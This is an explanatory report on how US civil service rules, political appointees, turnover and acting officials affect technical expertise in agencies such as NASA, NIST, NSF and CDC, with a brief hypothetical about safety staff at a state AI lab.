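# Political appointees, civil service protections and Schedule F: can US government technical expertise outlast a change of administration?

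## Who works in a US technical agency and what continuity means

The executive branch of the United States government has about two million civilian employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*. The great majority are career employees, whom agencies hire on merit and expect to serve presidents of either party. The president or the president's team chooses a small number of political appointees to lead them, and these appointees normally leave when the administration does. In agencies that fly spacecraft, forecast storms or review medicines, appointees set the goals and career staff supply most of the knowledge needed to meet them.

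Technical continuity is an agency's ability to keep doing skilled work to the same standard while its leaders and staff change. For more than a century the United States has relied largely on civil service law to provide it. Since 2025 the second Trump administration has strained this arrangement by shrinking the science agencies and moving about 8,000 career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which has weaker protection against dismissal. The same problem would arise in a state AI lab, a hypothetical government-owned or government-directed laboratory that builds the most advanced AI systems. Its safety staff would test those systems for danger and advise on whether to proceed, and they could end up working for an administration that wanted to stop their work.

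### The layers of an agency

The president nominates the head of a typical technical agency, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The head works with other appointees who need no Senate vote. *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, a study by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, divides these appointees into three groups. Schedule C appointees hold confidential or policy-determining posts, such as chief of staff, policy adviser or liaison to Congress. Noncareer executives run offices and programs. The rest sit mostly on boards and commissions or work in the Executive Office of the President, so they matter less inside a laboratory. Including the Senate-confirmed posts, a president can make more than 4,000 appointments, compared with a few dozen to a few hundred in most other advanced democracies.

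The Partnership argues that appointees who don't need Senate confirmation face little or no independent check on their skills, because the White House personnel office picks them. This is slightly overstated for noncareer executives, who do face two checks, though both come from inside the administration. The agency head must certify that they are qualified for the post, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes and oversees federal personnel rules, must approve the appointment.

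The next layer is the Senior Executive Service (SES), whose managers run major programs and connect the appointees with everyone below. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026) explains that Congress created the SES in 1978 to keep leadership steady from one president to the next. It had about 6,600 members in mid-2026, about 87 percent of them career executives. Noncareer executives may fill up to 10 percent of SES positions across the government and up to 25 percent in any one agency. The government-wide cap is based on all positions, including empty ones, so the political share of executives actually at work can exceed 10 percent when career posts are vacant.

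About half of SES positions are "career reserved", so only career appointees may hold them. Congress wanted this for work where the public has to trust the government's impartiality, such as collecting taxes or awarding contracts. The other half are "general" positions, open to both career and political executives. Positions can be reclassified. In February 2025 OPM told agencies to request that their chief information officers, the executives in charge of computing and data, be changed from career reserved to general. OPM argued that the job now involves making policy on politically controversial topics. The change lets political appointees fill a post that most outsiders would call technical.

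Scientists, engineers, analysts and technicians work below the executives. Most are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades, and many stay through several administrations. Agencies also use term employees, temporary employees and contractors. Term employees serve for more than one year but less than four, usually on a special project or during an unusual workload. Temporary employees serve for a year at most. Contractors work for private firms and hold no federal appointment.

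NASA has relied on contractors so heavily that its leadership now calls it a problem. In February 2026 the administrator, Jared Isaacman, gave managers 30 days to identify outsourced or missing expertise and propose which core roles should move into the civil service (SpacePolicyOnline, *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies*). He wanted to keep contractors mainly for short assignments, surges and specialties outside NASA's core. A month later NASA and OPM launched NASA Force, which recruits technical specialists for terms of about two years (SpacePolicyOnline, *Isaacman's "NASA Force" Envisions Term-Limited Industry Positions in NASA*, 2026).

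### Three classes of service

Federal law sorts these employees into the competitive service, the excepted service and the Senior Executive Service (SES). An employee's category determines how they are hired and what an agency must do to dismiss them.

The competitive service is the largest part of the civil service. Applicants go through an examination, which may be a written test or a rating of their education and experience. Anyone who meets the minimum requirements and scores at least 70 out of 100 is eligible. The hiring manager receives enough names from the top of the list to consider at least three people for each post. A new permanent employee normally serves one year on probation and gains full career status after three years of continuous service. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can let an agency skip the competition when candidates are very scarce or the need is critical.

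Merit hiring has also become more political. OPM's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 required job announcements at grade GS-5 and above to include four essay questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). One question asks applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

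About a third of executive-branch employees are in the excepted service, which Congress, the president or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has exempted from competitive examination. The Congressional Research Service lists seven schedules within it.

| Schedule | Posts it covers |
|---|---|
| A | Jobs for which an examination is impracticable, such as attorneys, chaplains and short-term posts that meet a critical need |
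| B | Similar jobs, but with qualification standards that applicants must meet; includes some policy analysis, teaching and technical assistance |
| C | Political posts of a confidential or policy-determining kind |
| D | Students and recent graduates, including some in science and engineering |
| E | Administrative law judges, who decide disputes inside agencies |
| Policy/Career | Career posts that influence policy and do not normally change hands with the presidency |
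| G | Policy-making or policy-advocating posts that do normally change hands with the presidency; new in 2025 |

Most excepted employees have the same rights to notice and appeal as competitive service employees, though many must first serve two years instead of one. Staff in Schedules C, Policy/Career and G do not have these rights.

Scientists can work under almost any part of this scheme. A young engineer may enter through Schedule D and an urgently needed specialist through Schedule A, while a laboratory director may belong to the SES. Congress can also exempt whole groups by statute, as it did when it let the secretary of defense create intelligence positions in the excepted service. Lawmakers who set up a new technical body can therefore choose how far the ordinary rules apply to its staff.

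### How the system arose

For much of the nineteenth century, winning politicians handed federal jobs to their supporters, a practice known as the spoils system. In 1881 Charles Guiteau, a disappointed office-seeker, shot President James Garfield. The public clamor after Garfield's death made reform impossible to delay, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Backgrounder on the Pendleton Act*, a US government history. The Pendleton Act of January 1883 created a Civil Service Commission and required that a list of "classified" jobs be filled on merit. The list at first covered fewer than 15,000 jobs, about a tenth of the total. By 1897 it covered 86,000, almost half of all federal jobs, and by 1919 more than 70 percent.

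The Act dealt with hiring and left firing largely alone. An encyclopedia entry, *Civil Service Acts (1883)*, describes this as closing the "front door" while leaving the "back door" open, since officials still commonly removed classified employees for political reasons. In 1897 President William McKinley ordered that employees be removed only for just cause, with written reasons and a chance to reply. A later president could cancel that order, but in the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912 Congress put the just-cause standard into statute, defining just cause as whatever would promote "the efficiency of the service". An agency that dismisses a protected employee for misconduct must still connect the misconduct to that efficiency. The 1912 Act also barred interference with employees' right to give information to Congress, which is useful to experts whose superiors want them to stay silent.

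The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which Congress passed partly in response to the Watergate scandal, created most of the present civil service structure. It put merit principles into statute for the first time, including protection from improper political influence, according to Government Executive's *Historical Roots* (1999). It also created the Senior Executive Service (SES), which replaced at least 60 separate systems for employing top managers. But Congress left the president broad power to exempt positions from the competitive service, which President Trump used in 2020 to create Schedule F, the forerunner of Schedule Policy/Career.

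### The bodies that police the rules

Until the end of 1978, the Civil Service Commission both wrote the personnel rules and judged appeals under them. Reformers saw this as a conflict of interest and divided the commission's work, according to the *MSPB CY 1979 Annual Report* from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took over rule-making and management. The MSPB took over employees' appeals and gained the power to review OPM's significant actions. A third agency, the Federal Labor Relations Authority, deals with unions.

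The Office of Special Counsel began as part of the MSPB and became an independent agency in 1989. It investigates and prosecutes cases, while the board acts as a court. Its main task is to protect staff from 14 prohibited personnel practices, above all retaliation against whistleblowers, according to the office's *Our Agency & Mission*. It also runs a confidential channel for employees to report wrongdoing and enforces the Hatch Act, which limits partisan activity by government staff.

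Congress tried to make the MSPB independent of the White House. The board has three members, no more than two from one party, who serve single seven-year terms. By statute, the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB)*. This limit on removal has lost most of its force. The Supreme Court allowed President Trump to remove MSPB members, and in June 2026 it struck down the equivalent protection for Federal Trade Commission members, overturning a 1935 precedent, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

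The separation between the body that writes the rules and the one that judges appeals has also weakened. *New OPM Appeals Programs* (2026), from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), explains final rules under which OPM replaces the MSPB as judge of new appeals over layoffs, probationary dismissals and findings that a person is unsuitable for federal work. OPM justifies the change on grounds of speed, since the board resolved only 55.8 percent of its cases in fiscal year 2025 within 120 days. It also promises to keep its adjudicators separate from anyone involved in the disputed action. But the OPM director, a presidential appointee, can reopen a decision before it becomes final. The change matters particularly to technical teams because agencies usually abolish a whole unit through a layoff (formally a reduction in force). The MSPB still hears appeals by tenured employees against individual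 dismissal.

### Four parts of technical continuity

These rules all concern jobs, but an agency's ability to do skilled work depends on more than who holds a job. That ability can be divided into four parts, each of which can fail while the others remain intact.

About 4,000 civil servants, around a fifth of the workforce, left NASA in 2025 under the deferred resignation program, which paid employees for some months if they agreed to resign, according to Payload's *NASA to Grow Civil Servant Workforce Under Isaacman*. Outsiders can measure the scale of such a loss by headcount, but they can't tell from it whether those who left included the only three people who understood a particular engine.

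That understanding is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing the work and never fully write down, such as which instrument drifts in cold weather or why an earlier team rejected a tempting design. An agency usually loses it when those people leave, but a fully staffed agency can also lose it if its employees spend years supervising outside firms and stop building things themselves. Isaacman's directive, which NASA Watch published as *NASA Announces A New Directive* (2026), makes roughly this diagnosis and calls for NASA to regain the ability to build and repair critical components. The directive argues for a policy and doesn't measure lost skill, so it is better evidence of what NASA's leaders fear than of how much skill the agency has lost. The remedies also differ in what they restore. A contractor who becomes a civil servant brings years of experience with NASA work,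 while a specialist on a two-year term fills a gap quickly but leaves before an ordinary recruit would have gained full career status.

Authority is the power to act on a finding, whether by stopping a launch, failing a product or publishing a result. NASA calls its version "technical authority". In a May 2026 message to staff, which appears in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026), the director of NASA's Goddard center said that one reason for bringing mission-critical posts into the civil service was to strengthen that authority. The message concerned a facility in West Virginia that independently checks NASA's software, whose inspectors would be of little use without authority. At headquarters, NASA has given its associate administrator the additional role of chief engineer, to secure "continuity and autonomy" in critical engineering decisions.

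Civil service law protects a career employee's post and pay but does little for their authority, since no appointee has to take their advice. Once an agency head has been in office for 120 days, they can also reassign a career executive to another post in the same area on 15 days' notice, and an executive who refuses can lose the job. Continuity requires that findings still reach the people who decide and that staff can still use whatever powers the rules give them. It does not require that experts always win, because elected governments are entitled to overrule them.

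Finally, skilled staff need access to data and equipment. A forecaster without satellite readings or a test engineer without a test stand can remain employed for years without producing anything. Staff can lose access through a budget cut, a lapsed contract, a closed building or a withdrawn security clearance. An agency that examines private companies' products may also depend on those companies' cooperation. The MSPB hears appeals over removals, demotions, long suspensions and short furloughs. An employee who loses access to a laboratory but keeps the same job and pay generally cannot bring a case to it, unless the loss was a reprisal for whistleblowing or some other prohibited practice.

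## How many political appointees there are, how long they stay and how their programs perform

Career experts need political appointees to act on their findings, so technical continuity depends partly on how many appointees an agency has, how long they stay and how well they manage. President Trump had 2,928 noncareer executives and Schedule C appointees in office at the end of July 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*, the most under any administration in at least 40 years. The previous record was 2,531, under President Clinton.

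### Numbers and limits

In January 2026 the Partnership for Public Service counted 1,835 Schedule C appointees and 770 noncareer executives. The Schedule C figure was already a record, above the 1,783 that President George H. W. Bush reached at the end of his third year. The number of noncareer executives was eight below President Clinton's peak. President Trump also hired unusually fast, ending the first year of his second term with 2,571 appointees of both kinds, compared with 1,533 at the same point in his first term and 1,793 at the same point in President Biden's.

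| Type of appointee | Number | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed | About 240 in the Cabinet departments (July 2026) | Congress creates the posts by statute |
| Noncareer SES | 770 (January 2026) | 10 percent of SES positions across the government, 25 percent in any one agency |
| Schedule C | 1,835 (January 2026) | None |
| Schedule G | At least 25 (October 2026) | None |

The figure for Senate-confirmed officials is calculated from the Partnership for Public Service's *Quiet Chaos*, which reports that 27 departures were 11.4 percent of the total. The table leaves out Senate-confirmed officials in independent agencies and the presidential appointees who sit on boards or work in the White House.

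OPM must authorize each Schedule C post, but no law limits their number. The Partnership wants Congress to cap them at about 1,600. Even that would far exceed the total number of political appointees of all kinds in most other advanced democracies. Such comparisons are rough, because countries draw the line between political and career posts differently. The gap may also have narrowed. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) cites research that found appointee numbers rising in Australia, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Spain as well as the United States.

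### How appointees came to hold more than 10 percent of filled executive posts

Noncareer executives are the only large group of appointees with a numerical cap, and in 2025 the cap stopped working as Congress had intended. Resignations, retirements and dismissals cut the number of career executives by 28 percent, from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026. The 770 noncareer executives then made up 11.7 percent of the 6,607 executives. The Partnership found that their share had not previously passed 10 percent since at least 1998.

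This is legal because the 10 percent cap applies to all SES positions, including empty ones. For 770 appointees to be within the cap, the government needs at least 7,700 positions. Only 6,607 were filled, so at least 1,093 must have been empty. If no career executives had departed, the same 770 appointees would have made up 8.7 percent of the total. The departures therefore explain all of the excess over 10 percent, and more of them would raise the political share even with no new appointments.

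The Partnership proposes applying the cap to filled posts instead. With 5,837 career executives at work, that rule would have allowed 648 noncareer executives, and the administration would have had to remove 122.

The law also lets agencies fill up to 5 percent of SES positions with limited appointees, who serve for up to three years, or up to 18 months in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service treats these as a kind of political appointment because they involve no merit competition. A president could therefore fill up to 15 percent of SES positions without merit competition. At least 3,571 positions must remain career reserved, a minimum that OPM set in 1980. That minimum also counts positions rather than people, so it doesn't guarantee that 3,571 career executives will be at work. The 25 percent cap applies to each agency as a whole, and Lewis found that appointees sometimes exceeded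 that share in bureaus with few executives.

### Schedule G

President Trump created Schedule G in July 2025, arguing that it filled a gap (Federal Register, 2025). Schedule C covered political staff whose work was confidential or policy-determining, but no schedule covered political staff who made or advocated policy. He also cited a need to improve the Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Guidance on Executive Order Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2025) traced the terms "policy-making" and "policy-advocating" to existing federal personnel law.

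Schedule G is limited to posts that normally change hands with the presidency, but the White House's *Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service* includes any post whose appointment needs approval from the White House personnel office. The White House can therefore meet this part of the definition by deciding that its own office must approve the appointment.

Schedule G appeared to be unused for more than a year, until an October 2026 update to OPM's data listed 25 appointees, 22 of them at Veterans Affairs, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Appointments off the books* (2026). The first had started work in August 2025. OPM did not propose a regulation until September 2026, and until one takes effect, Schedule G has none of the limits that apply to Schedule C. OPM must approve each Schedule C post, and agencies may not lend Schedule C staff to the White House. *Trump quietly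 hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reported OPM's reply that the executive order had established the category and that OPM had issued guidance. The reply answers the question of legal authority but not the complaint about missing limits.

The 25 Schedule G appointees make up less than 1 percent of the political workforce, so the schedule has changed little so far. It would matter more if Congress capped Schedule C, because a president could then hire the same people under Schedule G. The delay in reporting also shows how hard it is for outsiders to track appointments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, warned that without accurate data on who holds senior posts, the public may not know who is accountable for key decisions.

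### Appointees inside science agencies

Science agencies used to have few political appointees below the Senate-confirmed head. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, had no such appointees for much of 2009 to 2021 and now has seven, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Expertise replaced*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had one from 2009 to 2018 and now has 12. *Precedent abandoned*, also from the Partnership, lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety, among 16 agencies and subagencies that had no such appointees between 2009 and 2024 but at least one by March 2026. Appointees have also moved into budget, technology and procurement offices, where they can affect a laboratory's equipment and contracts without changing its scientific staff.

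Several of these agencies lost career leaders at the same time. The number of career executives at the CDC fell by 42.9 percent. At the US Geological Survey, which monitors earthquakes and water supplies, it has fallen by 70.6 percent since December 2024. A single bureau has few senior executives, so these percentages can represent small numbers of people. Losing them can still be serious, because they run the bureau's main programs.

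Seven or 12 appointees can have a large effect if they control grants or publications. The Partnership reports that appointees at the CDC dictated priorities for the agency's weekly medical journal and withheld studies on bird flu and the COVID-19 vaccine. It attributes such interventions to the influx of political staff, but the evidence for that link is thin because a Senate-confirmed agency head could have given the same orders through career managers. The Partnership also concedes that nobody outside government can tell what many of the new appointees do, because OPM has to publish details of individual posts only once a year.

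### How long appointees stay

In the first 18 months of Trump's second term, a record 934 noncareer executives and Schedule C appointees left the government, more than twice as many as under Biden or Obama. This is partly because Trump hired more people. Of those hired, 24.6 percent had left, compared with 18.4 percent under Biden, 20.4 percent under Obama and 28.3 percent in Trump's first term. The Department of Commerce, which houses the weather service and the government's AI testing center, had the highest rate of any Cabinet department, at 32.4 percent.

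Nearly 45 percent of those who left had served less than a year, and a quarter had served six months or less, according to the Partnership. These figures are a poor guide to how long a typical appointee stays, because they cover only people who had left by month 18. The three-quarters who remained will raise the average. But OPM's data can also make appointees seem to stay longer than they do. OPM records a leaver's total federal service, including any earlier government job, and doesn't count a move to another agency as a departure, even though the first agency has lost its manager.

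The 27 Senate-confirmed officials who left Cabinet departments in the same period had served an average of eight months, after waiting nearly five months for confirmation. An average of 4.3 such officials had left by that point under George W. Bush, Obama and Biden. The Partnership expects more departures because turnover normally rises in a president's third year. Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026) put turnover among the most senior White House staff at 37 percent by June 2026.

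Data from the George W. Bush administration are a better guide to time in a particular job. Lewis found that career executives heading federal bureaus had been in their posts for an average of 38.3 months, compared with 20.0 months for Senate-confirmed appointees and 16.7 months for noncareer executives. These figures count only time served up to the date of measurement, so completed terms would be longer for all three groups. But bureaus run by appointees would probably change leaders about twice as often as those run by career executives.

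### Do career managers run better programs?

To find out whether these differences affect results, Lewis used the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, used PART to grade almost every federal program between 2002 and 2008. Agency officials and OMB examiners jointly answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program, such as whether it achieved its annual performance goals. OMB turned the answers into four scores from 0 to 100 and combined them into a total. Results counted for 50 percent of the total, purpose and design for 20 percent, management for 20 percent and strategic planning for 10 percent.

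Lewis matched 614 graded programs with the 245 bureau chiefs responsible for them. About a quarter of the chiefs were career executives.

| Bureau chief | Had worked in the bureau before | Average results score | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career executive | 71% | 56.1 | 69.6 |
| Noncareer executive | 37% | 39.1 | 58.7 |
| Senate-confirmed appointee | 25% | 47.4 | 63.5 |

Some of this gap could arise because appointees run different kinds of programs. Lewis therefore used regression, a statistical method, to compare programs that were alike in other measured respects, including their type and budget, the number of graded programs in the bureau, and the political conditions when the program began. Programs under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower. Lewis compares this to the distance between the 5th and 10th percentiles of all programs, or between the 90th and 95th.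 Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

The finding is firmest for Senate-confirmed appointees and unsettled for noncareer executives. After the adjustments, noncareer executives scored 2.8 points below career ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Political Appointees and the Competence of Federal Program Management* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2006) also found that the two groups performed about equally well in the first 234 programs graded. But when Lewis counted each manager once, instead of each program, noncareer executives did clearly worse.

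Lewis then compared managers by background instead of by whether they were career officials or appointees. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before taking charge scored about 4 to 6 points higher. Each additional 10 months in post added 2 to 2.5 points, though longer tenure stopped helping after seven to ten years. Neither business experience nor a graduate degree made a measurable difference.

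Career chiefs were 46 percentage points more likely than Senate-confirmed ones to have worked in the bureau, which on these estimates would account for roughly 2 points of the gap on average. At the rate above, their extra 18 months in post would account for about 4 more, or somewhat less because the benefit fades over time. Together the two advantages would explain most or all of the gap. If so, an appointee who had worked in the bureau and stayed for several years should do about as well as a career chief. Lewis therefore suggests that presidents who want to keep their appointees could choose people who have held similar posts before.

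Programs whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher, about twice the advantage associated with career chiefs. Such chiefs made up only 7 percent of the sample, and Congress may give fixed terms to agencies that are already well run. Still, the finding suggests that job security may matter as much to performance as how a chief is appointed.

### Appointees from the campaign

Gallo and Lewis's *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* extended the comparison to all 1,016 programs that OMB graded and separated appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party from other appointees. Programs under appointees in general scored about 5 to 7 points below those under career executives. Programs under campaign or party appointees scored a further 9 to 13 points lower.

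The general gap is based on hundreds of programs, but the campaign gap is based on far fewer. Only eight managers, in charge of 57 programs, had worked on the campaign staff. Including former party staff raises this to 16 managers and 84 programs. When Gallo and Lewis compared programs within the same department, the campaign gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. When they counted anyone whom newspapers had linked to the campaign, they found almost no difference at first, but a gap of about 8 points after removing programs nominally run by Cabinet secretaries. Campaign appointees probably did perform worse, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

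The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows how such appointments can also drive out expertise lower in the agency. President George W. Bush first chose Joseph Allbaugh, a campaign manager, to lead it, and many experienced career staff left during the administration's first two years. Congress and the press later blamed Allbaugh's successor, Michael Brown, for the agency's poor response to Hurricane Katrina. Gallo and Lewis argue that specialists have less reason to stay and build up knowledge if the top jobs go to people with political connections. The FEMA case fits that argument, but a single case can't establish that the appointments caused the departures.

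### How far to trust the scores

PART measured whether a program had clear goals, sound plans and documented results, as judged by the agency and the White House. In a survey of career executives in 2007 and 2008, fewer than 18 percent of those involved in the PART process said that the scores generally or almost always reflected real differences between programs in their agency. About 37 percent said that they rarely or never did. When Gallo and Lewis kept only the agencies where more than half of the executives thought the scores reflected real differences at least sometimes, the gap between appointees and career managers did not shrink.

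Political bias is a second possible distortion. Programs in conservative agencies scored 4 to 8 points higher than those in liberal ones, which could reflect better management or favoritism by a Republican White House. Lewis argues that favoritism would have raised the scores of the president's own appointees, so the true gap between their programs and those run by career managers would be larger than the measured one. This is persuasive, but it doesn't address the possibility that long-serving managers were simply better at completing the assessment. Gallo and Lewis acknowledge that some executives scored higher for this reason. Experience in the bureau and time in the job would then raise a program's score even if the public received no better service.

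A harder problem is that managers were not assigned to programs at random, and appointees tended to run larger ones. The average budget was $2.2 billion for programs under Senate-confirmed chiefs and $411 million for those under career chiefs. OMB graded each program only once, so neither study could compare the same program's performance under both kinds of manager. Lewis controlled for budget and program type, but no control can fully capture how difficult a program is to run.

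In *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"*, Lewis also uses facts such as the point in a president's term when OMB graded a program to predict whether an appointee was in charge. If those facts affect the score in no other way, they can help separate the manager's effect from the program's difficulty. This check gave no sign that the main estimates were wrong, but that is weak evidence that they are unbiased. Lewis also warns that the timing of a grade might itself affect the score if agencies learned how to complete the forms. The appendix includes stronger evidence against the suspicion that Republican appointees wanted some programs to fail. When Lewis removed programs created while Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, the gap in scores between appointee-run programs and others grew.

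The appendix also reports a weaker result for the verbal grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", that OMB gave programs alongside numerical scores. Appointees' programs received lower grades on average, but after adjustment the estimated difference was -0.14 on the model's scale with a standard error of 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lewis sets this result aside because a handful of grades carry less information than a 100-point scale and are easier to manipulate. Both reasons are fair, but a large effect should still have appeared in the grades. In the later and larger dataset, Gallo and Lewis found a significant gap in the verbal grades, at least among the agencies with the most trusted scores.

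The evidence for what explains the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. When Lewis compared managers within the same department, the benefit of longer tenure shrank and lost statistical significance. Gallo and Lewis found no benefit from earlier work in the bureau, and a benefit from tenure of only about 0.7 points a year, roughly a quarter of the original estimate. The rough calculation above, which attributes most or all of the gap to experience and tenure, may therefore overstate their role.

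All three studies use the same scoring system from the same administration, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also focus on the people in charge of programs and barely cover Schedule C advisers and assistants, who make up most of the appointees added since 2025. The evidence is a reason for caution about replacing a career bureau chief with an appointee, but it provides no estimate of the harm, if any, from adding an adviser to the agency head's office.

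### What appointees contribute

Appointees connect agencies to the voters' choice of president. Career specialists can become attached to existing programs, and a civil service that elections cannot redirect may pursue its own aims. Gilmour and Lewis note in their literature review that defenders of the American system also argue that outsiders bring new ideas and counteract inertia. Robert Maranto, whom they cite, found that career executives generally regard appointees as competent.

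In Lewis's study of PART scores, programs run by managers who had worked in the White House or Congress scored 13 to 14.5 points higher on purpose and design, which covers whether a program has a clear aim and a suitable structure. People with this experience seem better at turning what elected officials want into a workable brief. Their programs did not score higher overall, however, and programs run by appointees as a group scored slightly below those run by career executives even on purpose and design. The advantage is specific to White House or congressional experience, which many appointees lack.

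Technical agencies may do best with a mix of political and career personnel. Lewis describes research on state governments' revenue forecasts, a skilled task whose errors can be measured. Agencies that paired an appointed director with career staff, or a career director with staff whom the government could dismiss at will, forecast more accurately than agencies that were political at both levels or career at both. Studies of federal forecasters found no such difference in current-year forecasts, so the state result may not apply everywhere. Where it does, an agency benefits from having both people who answer to elected leaders and people who have no stake in pleasing them.

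## What happens to leadership at a change of administration

When a new president takes office, agencies lose nearly all their political leaders at once. The government loses close to 3,000 top managers each time, as Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis note in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2016). Career executives then run much of the government until the new appointees arrive, which takes more than a year for some posts.

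### From election to confirmation

By September 15 of an election year, each agency must have a succession plan for its senior political posts. After the election in early November, the president-elect sends small agency review teams to interview career staff and report on each agency's budget, problems and pending decisions. The outgoing appointees resign by inauguration day, January 20, so the incoming administration has at most about 11 weeks to learn from them.

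Noncareer executives and Schedule C staff can start work immediately. For the Senate-confirmed posts above them, the White House vets a candidate and the president sends a nomination to the Senate. A committee examines the nominee, usually at a hearing, and then the full Senate votes. President Biden's nominees spent an average of 121 days in committee and 70 days waiting for a vote by the full Senate, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Understanding Committee and Floor Delays During The Senate Confirmation Process* (2024).

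In September 2025 the Senate changed its rules so that it could approve many nominees in a single vote. This shortened the final stage of confirmation but not the committee stage. By day 400 of President Trump's second term, his nominees had waited an average of 157 days, compared with 78 in his first term, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*.

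Average confirmation times rise during a term because the Senate confirms Cabinet secretaries first. The Partnership for Public Service calculated that the first 14 confirmations of 2025 took an average of 10.4 days. By day 200 of the term, the average had reached 94 days, compared with 54 in Trump's first term and 25 under President Reagan, according to Brookings. Lower-level nominees, such as assistant secretaries, wait longest, and many officials who oversee technical work are at that level.

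### How many posts stay empty

In late November 2026, nearly 100 of about 300 Senate-confirmed leadership posts in the 15 Cabinet departments were vacant, and only 29 of those had a nominee, according to Politico figures in Political Wire's *Time Is Running Out for Trump’s Unconfirmed Nominees* (2026). A month earlier, 249 posts across the government had no nominee, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Fear Leaks as Trump Crisis Makes History*. The Partnership for Public Service told the Washington Post that vacancies were at their highest since the Reagan administration, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin ‘running out of time’ to fill posts* (2026).

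A Justice Department full of acting officials is typical at the start or end of an administration but "exceedingly rare" in the middle, according to Matthew Axelrod, a senior department official under President Obama, quoted in *Trump's DOJ is running short on Senate-confirmed leaders*.

Slow confirmation is only part of the cause, because nominations have also slowed. President Trump made 452 nominations in 2025 but only 126 in roughly the first half of 2026, 30 percent below the average for presidents from Reagan to Biden. The Partnership for Public Service found nine White House staff with personnel work in their job titles, compared with 17 at the same point under Biden. It also suggests that Trump prefers acting officials, and he has said they give him "more flexibility". Trent Morse, a former deputy director of the personnel office, defended the slower pace to the Washington Post, saying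 candidates need more thorough vetting after the initial rush.

Vacancies will probably increase in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. In November 2026 Trump urged senators to confirm 161 pending nominees, 25 of them judges, according to Business Standard's *Trump urges US Senate to confirm 161 pending nominations after midterm loss*.

### The Vacancies Act

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 determines who may temporarily fill most Senate-confirmed posts. The departing official's "first assistant", usually the principal deputy, takes over automatically. The president can instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency. That employee must be paid at grade GS-15 or above and have worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

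| Situation | How long an acting official may serve |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vacancy | 210 days |
| Post empty on a new president's inauguration day, or vacated in the next 60 days | 300 days |
| Nomination before the Senate | Until the Senate acts on it or the president withdraws it |
| First or second nomination fails | Another 210 days |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the AI testing center, went through this process after the 2025 inauguration. Craig Burkhardt became acting director in January 2025, so the 300 days would have run out in mid-November. In October President Trump nominated Arvind Raman, an engineering dean, and the nomination extended the limit. The Senate confirmed Raman in May 2026 in a single vote on nearly 50 nominations, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Raman to Lead NIST*. By then NIST had gone 16 months without a confirmed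 director, even though the White House and the Senate had followed the law.

Once the time limit passes, only the agency head may carry out duties that the law reserves for the vacant post. If anyone else does so, the action has no legal force. But most duties are not reserved in this way, and an agency can delegate them to the same acting official or to someone else. The Partnership for Public Service says this delegation has no time limit and is exempt from the Act's rules on who may serve. An agency can therefore be run largely by someone who is not allowed to be its acting director.

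### What acting leaders put off

The Partnership argues that acting officials rarely expect to stay, so they focus on the near term and put off long-range planning and investment in the organization. In a technical agency, that could mean delaying the replacement of an aging instrument or the creation of a new research team. Some acting officials also have another full-time job. In early 2026 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, also began leading the CDC in an acting role, although the two agencies have different missions and are headquartered in different states.

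The Partnership's argument is plausible, but it is based more on observation than measurement, and it doesn't fit every agency. An acting leader at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, has overseen some of the largest changes in the agency's history.

### The National Science Foundation

Sethuraman Panchanathan, NSF's last confirmed director, resigned in April 2025 as the agency began canceling large numbers of grants (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*). Brian Stone, the chief of staff and a 26-year veteran of NSF, took over the director's duties. NSF then canceled more than a thousand further grants. In April 2026 it announced that it would close its social, behavioral and economic sciences directorate, which gives out about $247 million a year. That September, in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026),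 Stone announced a new approach to grant-making that he described as consistent with the White House's research priorities.

Acting leaders may put off their own long-term plans while carrying out the president's. They have little standing to resist him, since he can replace them without waiting for the Senate. Stone's title was "Performing the Duties of the Director", which agencies often use when they have delegated an office's duties. The Vacancies Act's 210-day limit would have expired by late November 2025, about four months before the president nominated a successor.

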